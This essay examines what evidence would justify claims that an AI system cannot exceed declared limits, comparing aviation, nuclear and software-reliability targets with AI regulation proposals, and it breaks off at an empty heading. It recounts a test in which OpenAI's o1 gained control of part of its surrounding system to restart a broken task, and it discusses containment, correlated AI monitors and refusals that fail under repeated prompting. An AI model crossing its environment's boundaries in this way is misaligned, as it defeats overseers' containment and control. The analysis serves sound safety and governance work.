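# Standards of Evidence for Claims That an AI System Cannot Exceed Its Declared Bounds

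## What a bound claim says, and who would require one

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would let a developer train or run a system only after showing that it cannot exceed limits the developer declared in advance. The idea comes from ordinary engineering, where a bridge designer calculates what load the bridge will bear before construction starts, and an inspector can check the calculations. AI developers have no equivalent calculation. They choose data and a training method, train the model for weeks or months, and then learn what it can do, mostly by trying it. Some abilities are discovered long after release. A rule that requires a showing in advance therefore leaves several questions open, chiefly what kind of evidence would be enough.

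A *declared bound* is a limit on what an AI system can do, will do or can reach, which its developer states in advance. A *bound claim* is the claim that the system cannot exceed that limit.

A hypothetical developer declares that its new general-purpose model, which can write code and operate a computer, cannot complete a simulated multi-step network attack without human help or hints. The simulation is a cluster of machines set up like a small company's office network. To complete the attack, the model must break into one machine, find passwords there, use them to move to other machines, and copy a protected file from a server it could not reach at the start. This bound is about as concrete as such bounds get, yet people can mean quite different things by it.

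### Cannot do, will not do, cannot reach

If the declaration is a claim about capability, it means that the model could not complete the attack even if someone asked it to, gave it better tools or trained it further for the purpose. This is an *inability claim*. It assumes that no human helps during the attack, though people may help beforehand. The "even if" conditions matter most, because a model that fails a plain test may succeed with a better *harness*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but has not yet shown in tests, and *elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

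An inability claim is easy to believe for some systems. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, founder and director of the non-profit ControlAI, gave the example of a neural network trained only on medical images, to look for cancer, with no access to anything that executes code. Its developer can be fairly confident that it will not hack other systems. The general-purpose model in the network example was trained on a large part of the internet and runs code all day, so its developer cannot draw the same conclusion from its training and access.

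A behaviour claim is about what the model will do, regardless of what it can do. For example, a developer that has trained a model to refuse requests to attack a network might declare that it always refuses. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should keep ability and behaviour apart by treating capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make a model act on human values. The paper sorts control methods by whether they act on the training data, the learning process, or the deployed system (through filters and monitors). These methods support different claims. Leaving material about hacking out of the training data is evidence for inability, whereas refusal training is evidence about behaviour, since a model that refuses reliably may still be able to carry out the attack.

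A containment claim is about what the model can reach. For example, the developer might run the simulated attack on machines with no route to the internet and declare that the model cannot reach a real company's network from there. Whether this is true depends on how well the machines are isolated as much as on the model.

The literature on *safety cases* (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) is divided similarly. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists arguments from inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Trustworthiness is close to a behaviour claim, and control includes containment and other safeguards. Deference, relying on the judgement of other AI systems, has no counterpart among bound claims. The paper's inability argument is that the systems are incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". This is weaker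 than a claim about every setting, and somebody has to decide which settings are realistic.

The kinds of claim also depend on each other. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with modest skill can try to train the refusals away. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, tells regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model. On that assumption, a behaviour claim about such a model gives no more assurance than the inability claim behind it. Containment claims also depend on inability claims, because an enclosure that holds a model unable to break into networks may not hold one that can.

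All of these claims are universal negatives. The inability claim in the example means that the model does not complete the attack under any combination of prompt, harness and further training within the stated limits. One completed attack refutes the claim, but it remains unproven even after ten thousand failures. There are more combinations than anyone could run, testers try only those they think of, and a failure may reflect a clumsy prompt more than a weak model.

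A developer has roughly two ways around this. It can look for an argument that covers all the cases at once, as a mathematical proof does, or it can weaken the claim from "cannot" to "rarely does". If it declares that the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand under stated conditions, a single success no longer refutes the claim, and a large enough sample can support it.

### Choices in a standard of evidence

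Anyone who writes a standard for accepting bound claims has to decide exactly what is being claimed, how much confidence to require, how much effort should go into trying to refute the claim, and which side an unclear result counts against.

The wording of a bound claim can determine whether a model's behavior refutes it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti described a September 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1. The testers gave the model a broken computer-security puzzle that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of part of the surrounding system, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. By Miotti's account, it crossed one boundary but never left the server, and he conceded that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wanted outside inspectors to decide such cases under clear rules. The test would have refuted a developer's claim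 that "the model will stay inside its assigned environment" but not a claim that "the model will not leave the server."

Confidence is the *standard of proof*, or how strong the evidence must be before a regulator accepts the claim. Effort is separate, because a thousand failed attempts with one careless prompt can give a very precise estimate of how the model does with that prompt but little evidence of what a skilled attacker would get out of it. The last choice is the *burden of proof*, the rule on who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. An inconclusive result blocks the model's release if the burden lies with the developer, and allows it if the burden lies with the regulator.

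A regulator who is unsure whether a bound claim is true can make two errors. *False clearance* is accepting a false claim, which lets through a model that can complete the attack. *False alarm* is rejecting a true claim, which keeps a harmless model blocked.

A stricter standard reduces false clearances but increases false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers submit 100 claims like the one in the example, 80 true and 20 false, and the regulator has only test scores to judge them by. Under a lenient rule, it accepts a claim if the model never got past three quarters of the steps, and 76 true claims and 6 false ones pass. Tightening the rule to one quarter of the steps increases the *safety margin*, the distance required between measured performance and the declared bound. Now 56 true claims and 2 false ones pass, so false clearances fall from 6 to 2 and false alarms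 rise from 4 to 24. The stricter rule rejects five more harmless models for each false clearance it prevents. Someone who expects a single wrongly cleared model to cause a catastrophe will accept that tradeoff, but the developer of one of the harmless models probably won't.

This trade-off holds for a fixed body of evidence. Better elicitation can reduce both errors by separating the scores of able and unable models more clearly, but it takes time and skilled labour.

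Burdens on the developer run from fairly light to very heavy:

| Burden | What the developer shows in the network example | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith testing | Its own staff tried the simulation with reasonable care and the model failed | The staff missed a prompt or tool that works |
| Statistical confidence | The model failed so often that its success rate under the test conditions very likely lies below a stated figure | Conditions in use differ from those in the test |
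| Worst-case demonstration | Capable people with stated time, money and access tried to make the model succeed and could not | Someone has more resources, or a better technique appears |
| Proof | A mathematical argument covers every case within the claim | The assumptions, or the formal definition of "attack", do not fit the world |

The order is rough, because a regulator may learn more from a week of honest effort by good hackers than from a precise statistic on careless attempts.

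### Who asks for such a showing

Legislators have drafted their own versions, including California's vetoed bill SB 1047, but the most demanding ones come from advocates of strict limits on AI. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk, would require companies to demonstrate safety "through verifiable criteria" before they develop critical systems, so that regulators need not show danger. Under this rule, a company with unclear evidence has not met its burden of proof, but assigning that burden doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be.

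*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024, makes the demand a condition on the system itself. The plan aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans across general tasks, for at least twenty years. One of its safety conditions is "no unbounded AIs"; others rule out AIs that improve AIs and AIs that can break out of their environment. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti explained the condition on unbounded AIs by comparing AI systems with bridges and nuclear plants. Before deployment, he said, a developer should be able to state what the system will and will not be able to do under given conditions. He thought AlphaFold would pass because it only outputs predicted protein structures. When his interviewer suggested that "unbounded" then just meant "general", Miotti disagreed. He said nobody had yet bounded a general system, but he saw no reason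 in principle why better understanding could not make it possible, except perhaps at the far extreme of superintelligence.

He also narrowed the demand to capabilities that are dangerous or that a jurisdiction has made illegal, such as help with biological weapons, and said companies could choose how to show the bound. He said it would be proof enough, for example, to guarantee that the training data held no chemistry and that the model had not worked out any chemistry from the rest of the data. An auditor could at least begin to check the training data through records, but the claim about what the model has worked out is another universal negative, just as hard to establish as the claim it is supposed to support.

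The condition is not described consistently. In the interview, Miotti mostly spoke about what a system will be *able* to do. A separate ControlAI policy brief applies "No Unbounded AIs" to systems that lack a safety case, which it describes as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". That is a claim about behaviour. The difference is large in practice, since a model that can complete the network attack but reliably refuses might satisfy the brief and would fail an inability test. The stakes for the developer are also high, because under the brief a regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges.

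The essay *Bounded AI might be viable* gives the most careful definition of bounded AI. A bounded AI can have large effects, but these stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints there. An AI is unbounded if "we can't put justified upper bounds" on its capabilities that would rule out its causing a catastrophe. Because the bounds must be justified, whether a system is unbounded depends partly on what people know about it. A weak model that nobody has studied counts as unbounded, and good evidence could make it bounded without any change to its weights. A ban on unbounded systems therefore forbids running any system whose limits nobody can justify, and its scope depends almost entirely on the standard of evidence.

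Writing in March 2025, Aguirre makes the burden depend on the kind of system. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) had set separate requirements for training and deployment, at levels based partly on a classification by the AI company Anthropic. Aguirre keeps that layout and sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. FLOP, the unit used in his top tier, measures computation by the number of arithmetic operations.

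| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly safety cases that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits; national authorities approve both |
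| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus specifications such as controllability, a non-removable killswitch and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

Placing a system in a tier already requires a bound claim. The Future of Life Institute's own account of the scheme put OpenAI's o3, then newly released, in Tier 2 as a very general model with human-level reasoning. If o3 had also been strong in autonomy, it would have belonged in RT-3. The hypothetical developer with the network model faces the same boundary between tiers. It would like to claim that its model cannot complete a long task alone, but the phrase "can easily be made to" means that latent capability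 counts against it. If the model failed the simulated attack, that would support the developer's claim without settling it, since a model might be poor at hacking and still be able to run a business for a week.

RT-4 avoids the difficulty by counting computation. Aguirre grants that setting hard limits on the capabilities of complex, unpredictable software looks close to impossible, and he prefers a cap on computation because an inspector can verify it. He acknowledges the drawback that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

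His scheme is less clear about when developers must provide the guarantee. The body of the essay requires quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development for systems at the top of the licensing scale. In the table, the developer of an RT-3 system needs only an approved plan before training and must provide the guarantee at deployment. A regulator would have to choose between these, and requiring the guarantee before training would rule out evidence from testing the model, which would not exist yet.

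## Numerical safety targets in aviation, nuclear power and biological containment

People who want a quantitative guarantee for AI usually borrow the number from an industry that already has one. The best known comes from civil aviation, where a given catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators, microbiologists and space agencies have targets too. Each number depends on particular facts about the machine or organism, and it isn't obvious that the same facts hold for a trained model.

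### One in a billion flight hours

Certification rule 25.1309 covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply with it. The rule concerns *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects them to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The corresponding numerical target is an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

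The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should stay below one in ten million hours. Adding up every catastrophic condition to check the total would have been laborious. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them, and gave each an equal allowance:

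10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition was derived from three numbers: a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, the tenth of those accidents attributed to aircraft systems, and an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. Only the accident rate is close to a measurement. The tenth was a rough guess, and the hundred was chosen for convenience. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each just within its limit, they would together cause accidents at about the full historical rate.

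In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They did not think the requirement unreasonable, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The agency has kept the 1960s values because aircraft designed under the whole method, including its backups and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the values only as part of the method.

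### Why the figure leaves out software

Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion figure excludes software faults. This matters for AI because a trained model is software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a program, rather than wearing out, fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design.

The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing complex systems is impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers use *development assurance* instead. This is a disciplined process that is more rigorous where a malfunction could do more harm, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The usual standard for software is DO-178C. For the most critical software, developers must trace each requirement to the code and back, and run tests showing that every condition in every branching decision can affect the outcome.

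*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) quotes the 1992 edition of the airborne software standard, DO-178B, whose drafters concluded that no method they had examined could estimate the probability of remaining software errors reliably enough for certification. Littlewood found the alternative, relying on good development practice, unsatisfying. He argued that good practice is necessary, but that nobody had shown it to be sufficient for such extreme reliability, and that even a long record for one process would only give the average over many products. He and Strigini had already argued that if engineers quantify the rest of the risk, they shouldn't exempt software. Littlewood conceded that recent civil aircraft had borne out their engineers' claims, but he also pointed to the Ariane 5 rocket disaster, where engineers who were no less competent got it wrong.

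An AI developer could imitate DO-178C for its training code, filters and logs. But if the requirement is that the model cannot complete the simulated network attack, an inspector could not trace that requirement to any identifiable part of the weights.

### Reactors, bacteria and spacecraft

A reactor's protection system acts only when the reactor needs it, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, ran on about 100,000 lines of code and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. By Littlewood's account, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that rate acceptable. The plant also had a much simpler hard-wired backup. An AI developer whose evidence falls short by a factor of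 ten could likewise accept the weaker claim only if there were a safeguard against the harm besides the model's limits.

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 account from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the changes in American reactor safety goals from early proposals to present practice. In 1983 the commission adopted, for a trial period, a core-melt likelihood below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. Its final policy of 1986 omitted that objective and kept two about health. Under these, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the same limit applies to cancer deaths. The commission also proposed a guideline of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years. In 1998 its advisers asked for the core-damage figure of one in 10,000 to become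 a fundamental goal, as an NRC (2000) voting record shows.

Biological containment also has numerical targets. After scientists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defined a class of safer laboratory bacteria, weakened so that they should die outside the lab. The NIH requires that, under specified test conditions, fewer than one cell in 100 million let the engineered DNA escape, either by surviving or by transferring it to another organism. This limit is easier to check than the aviation figure because each cell is a trial. Ten millilitres of dense culture hold around ten billion cells, so a strain at the limit would leave about a hundred survivors to count.

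Under its planetary protection policy, the international Committee on Space Research asks that a mission to an icy moon such as Europa keep the chance of contaminating its ocean with Earth life below one in 10,000. Engineers traditionally estimated this chance by multiplying the number of microbes on board by their chances of surviving each stage of the journey. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against this method because many of the factors were uncertain and often not independent.

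| Field | What must not happen | Target | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | One particular catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | Per flight hour |
| Sizewell B | The main protection system fails when needed | 10⁻³ (at first 10⁻⁴) | Per demand |
| US reactors, 1983 trial goal | Large-scale core melt | 10⁻⁴ | Per reactor-year |
| US reactors, 1986 guideline | Large release of radioactive material | 10⁻⁶ | Per reactor-year |
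| Engineered bacteria (NIH) | Engineered DNA survives or spreads | 10⁻⁸ | Per cell, under specified conditions |
| Icy moons | Earth life contaminates an ocean | 10⁻⁴ | Per mission |

These targets use different units, so ranking them by strictness requires converting them first. The choice of unit would matter just as much for AI. Suppose a developer shows that its model completes the network attack in one attempt out of a million. If users make ten million attempts a day, about ten attacks will succeed each day.

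### Testing the conditions against a trained model

Engineers can calculate a tiny probability of failure for an aircraft system because they know roughly how its parts fail. Seals leak and valves stick, and engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show which combinations of these failures lead to disaster. When engineers lack this knowledge, the FAA does not require the calculation. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities, and accepts required design features or specific reliability tests instead. Nobody can draw a fault tree for the network model. Testers may notice that it usually stalls when it has to move from one machine to the next, without knowing why or what would get it past that point.

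The calculation also needs failure rates for the parts. Aircraft makers get these from long use, and the FAA warns that even these data are not usually precise. A new AI model has no service history, and its predecessor's record is weak evidence because developers train the successor to do more. AI developers have the advantage that they can run the same model thousands of times overnight, but these runs only provide data about situations somebody thought to test.

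Safety analyses reach very small failure probabilities mainly by assuming that failures are independent. If a hidden fault is present with probability one in a thousand, and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours, provided they are unrelated. The FAA therefore expects separate studies of anything that could cause both, such as a fire, a leak or a shared design error. The assumption often fails for software. Littlewood reports experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently, partly because their designers made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for any program. An AI developer that uses one language model to monitor another should also expect their failures to be correlated, because the two were probably trained on much of the same text.

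Littlewood's partial remedy is to back up the complex system with one so simple that it might have no flaws. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one in 100 chance that the simple one has a flaw. Even if a flawed backup fails every time the main system does, both fail together at most once in a million demands, as long as the flaw and the main system's failures are independent. An unplugged network cable is about simple enough to be such a backup, so the method suits containment claims much better than inability claims, which depend on the model alone.

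An aircraft's certificate also assumes a stable design. The FAA's finding holds for aircraft built, flown and maintained as approved, and anyone who modifies the design must at least check how the change affects the safety assessment. An AI developer can partly meet this condition by freezing a model's weights. But customers keep attaching new tools and harnesses, and an inability claim is meant to cover future modifications, including further training.

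Finally, the probability of a deliberate attack is harder to estimate than that of an accidental failure such as metal fatigue, because attackers look for weak points. Nuclear regulators ran into this problem with sabotage. In 1980 the NRC's advisers wrote that it would be hard to show a core-melt frequency much below one in 10,000 with high confidence, partly because of sabotage and earthquakes. A court later upheld the commission's refusal to consider sabotage risk at one plant. According to ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a summary of the case, the court accepted that existing techniques gave no meaningful basis for measuring that risk. The network model faces people who choose their inputs. An attacker who finds the one prompt in a million that works will send it again, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to one.

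How far a model falls short of the conditions depends on how it is used. A frozen model that a few trusted staff run on an isolated machine meets some of them reasonably well. A general-purpose model open to the public meets almost none, and most proposals for strict bounds concern this kind of model.

### Probability targets proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is far worse, he puts its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, gives his ceiling for catastrophe as one in 100 million a year.

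Russell concludes that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies an actual risk of about one in a thousand a year. The same article reports that the heads of AI companies personally estimate the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, over an unspecified period. A 10 per cent risk spread over a century would roughly match Russell's ratio, but the same risk in a single year would make the systems at least ten million times too dangerous.

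Russell's starting point of one meltdown in ten million years is also open to dispute, since it is a thousand times stricter than the core-melt goal that American regulators tried in 1983. If extinction must again be ten to a hundred times rarer than a meltdown, the American goal would limit the risk to between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. A risk of one in a thousand would still be far above that limit, so his conclusion holds. The risk estimate is the weaker part of his argument, because the figures for AI are opinions about something that has never happened, whereas the British regulators had an accident rate to start from. Russell's number is a reasonable limit on the risk people should tolerate, but it does not give an inspector anything to measure.

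Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, try to find a use for such numbers that takes this difficulty into account. They define a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a cap, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability beyond which a model needs further safeguards. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because a company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Risk thresholds can also express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, which helps a company allocate its safety effort consistently.

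Koessler and colleagues' main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, people don't understand well why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A threshold also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors or splitting the estimate among several people. One person might judge how much a model helps with the idea for a biological weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the agent. Splitting the estimate makes it harder for one person to steer the total, but errors can still compound. If the total is the product of the five estimates and each is too low by a factor of three, the total is too low by a factor of 243.

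Critics also object that a general-purpose technology has countless effects that its maker can't foresee. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, much as courts do when they limit liability. Another objection is that any threshold assigns a value to human life. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make that judgement, without stating it, every time they release a model.

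They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without settling them, at least until risk estimates improve. A company or regulator would first state the tolerable risk, then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and so work out which level of ability would bring the risk above the limit. In the network example, this means asking who would use such a model, against which companies, and with what losses. The answers help decide where to set the declared bound. Capability tests, whose results they consider much less uncertain than risk estimates, would then check whether the model stays within that bound.

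In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have set clear limits of this kind. The closest example they mention is Google's 2018 commitment not to build applications likely to cause overall harm, which they call a very vague risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to base these on capabilities instead of probabilities, as companies were already increasingly doing. As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any developer or regulator has since adopted a probability target.

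## How much statistical testing can show

A developer that weakens its claim from "cannot" to "rarely does" can test the claim by running the system many times and counting breaches of the declared bound. In the network example, a run is a breach if the model completes the attack and a clean trial if it doesn't.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of a breach, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

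(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at 95 per cent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI agents, calls this shortcut the rule of three and credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

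Ten clean attempts at the network attack give an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the model's success rate, so a model that succeeds one time in four could have produced them. Three hundred clean attempts lower the bound to about 1 per cent. At ten million uses a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 100,000 breaches a day. To lower the bound to one breach a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

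Extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total hours of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, noted that the wait also depends on how often the software reads input. Suppose a program may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions, and each test input takes a tenth of a second. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years if the program reads ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it reads one a month. Testing an AI system on 30 million short replies is similarly feasible. If each attempt at the network attack takes an hour, however, 30 million attempts need 30 million hours, which is about four months on 10,000 copies of the simulation.

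Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a table based on this calculation. The annex gives guidance on judging existing software by its past operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table, which covers software that acts only on demand, such as for an emergency shutdown, and software that runs continuously. Level 4 is the strictest.

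| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed (95% / 99% confidence) | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed (95% / 99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
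| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |

Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 as the last figure, which breaks the pattern and is almost certainly a misprint. The table uses the strict end of each band. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end, so its figures are ten times lower. Using the strict end, 300 clean attempts at the network attack would reach level 1, the lowest.

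### Debugging and duplicate programs

Engineers usually test a program repeatedly, fixing the faults they find. A *reliability-growth model* extrapolates the falling failure rate to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the last fault would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. This matches the figure for the aviation target only by coincidence. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates make the generous assumption that the trend holds far beyond the data.

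The returns diminish because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times the expected time. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it hasn't. An AI developer that trains away each harmful response its testers find faces the same problem, probably in a worse form, since further training can also change the model's responses to other prompts.

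Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and have the versions vote on the output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures are unrelated, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, this is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without assuming the failures are unrelated, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

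Testing the assumption of independence takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. In perhaps the best-known experiment on joint failures, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Redundancy is still worth having. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which a vote among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine, far less than the factor of several hundred thousand expected under independence in the example above.

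### Arguments from prior belief

A confidence bound ignores everything an assessor knows about a system apart from the test results. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor include other knowledge, as long as they first write it down as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability of the event people care about, which is a failure in future use. They begin with an assessor who has almost no opinion and gives every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without failure, this assessor's probability of getting through another t hours is

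t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system with a clean record has only an even chance of staying clean for as long again. Nearly the same reasoning applies to trials. After 300 clean attempts at the network attack, the chance that the next 300 are also clean is about one half, and the chance that the next ten million are all clean is about one in 33,000.

An assessor with a more favourable prior will reach a more favourable conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers have seen it run for a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an assessor must have believed beforehand to accept the system. In one of their examples, the assessor already gave it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised that by four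 percentage points to the required 50.

Such a prior needs support, and a developer might point to its earlier products. If all n products of the same process met their requirement, an assessor who started without an opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten models that stayed within their bounds, there would be a one in twelve chance that the next one will exceed them. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is much like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

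Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) treats this as the usual difficulty with Bayesian assessments. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to commit to only a few statements, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this program has no faults", and finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with them would allow. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

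If an assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that there are no faults and then sees n clean trials, the chance of another n clean trials is about 97 per cent in the worst case, which is far better than one half. Over an unlimited future, the worst case falls back to 90 per cent, the confidence the assessor began with. This is because the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on a failure rate too low to show up in the test but high enough to cause a failure eventually. The basic method assumes independent trials, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to trials that may influence each other.

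*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) argues that for long periods of use, assessors may do better to estimate the probability that a program has no relevant faults. A faultless program never fails, so any program's chance of surviving any number of runs is at least the chance that it is faultless. The paper imagines a fleet of 400 airliners that makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. If a system fails once in ten million flights, the fleet has about a 70 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. An assessor who is justifiably 90 per cent sure that the system has no relevant faults can claim at least a 90 per cent chance of no failures, however long the fleet flies.

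The weak point is the evidence for the 90 per cent. Bertolino and Strigini would want statistics on how many similar programs turned out to be faultless, but say hardly anyone collects them. They find such confidence plausible mainly for very simple programs, or for a specific kind of failure that a proof has ruled out. They recommend realistic tests even for developers who base their case on the program being perfect, because a program that isn't perfect can be very bad. The guidance system behind the Ariane 5 disaster, for example, had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

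An inability claim resembles a claim of perfection. A narrow system such as Miotti's medical-image network might well support one, but the claim is harder to support for a general-purpose model that has learned to refuse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many prompts which a model nearly always refuses will still produce a harmful answer if sent often enough. A developer who relies on refusals therefore has to argue about how often they fail.

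### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

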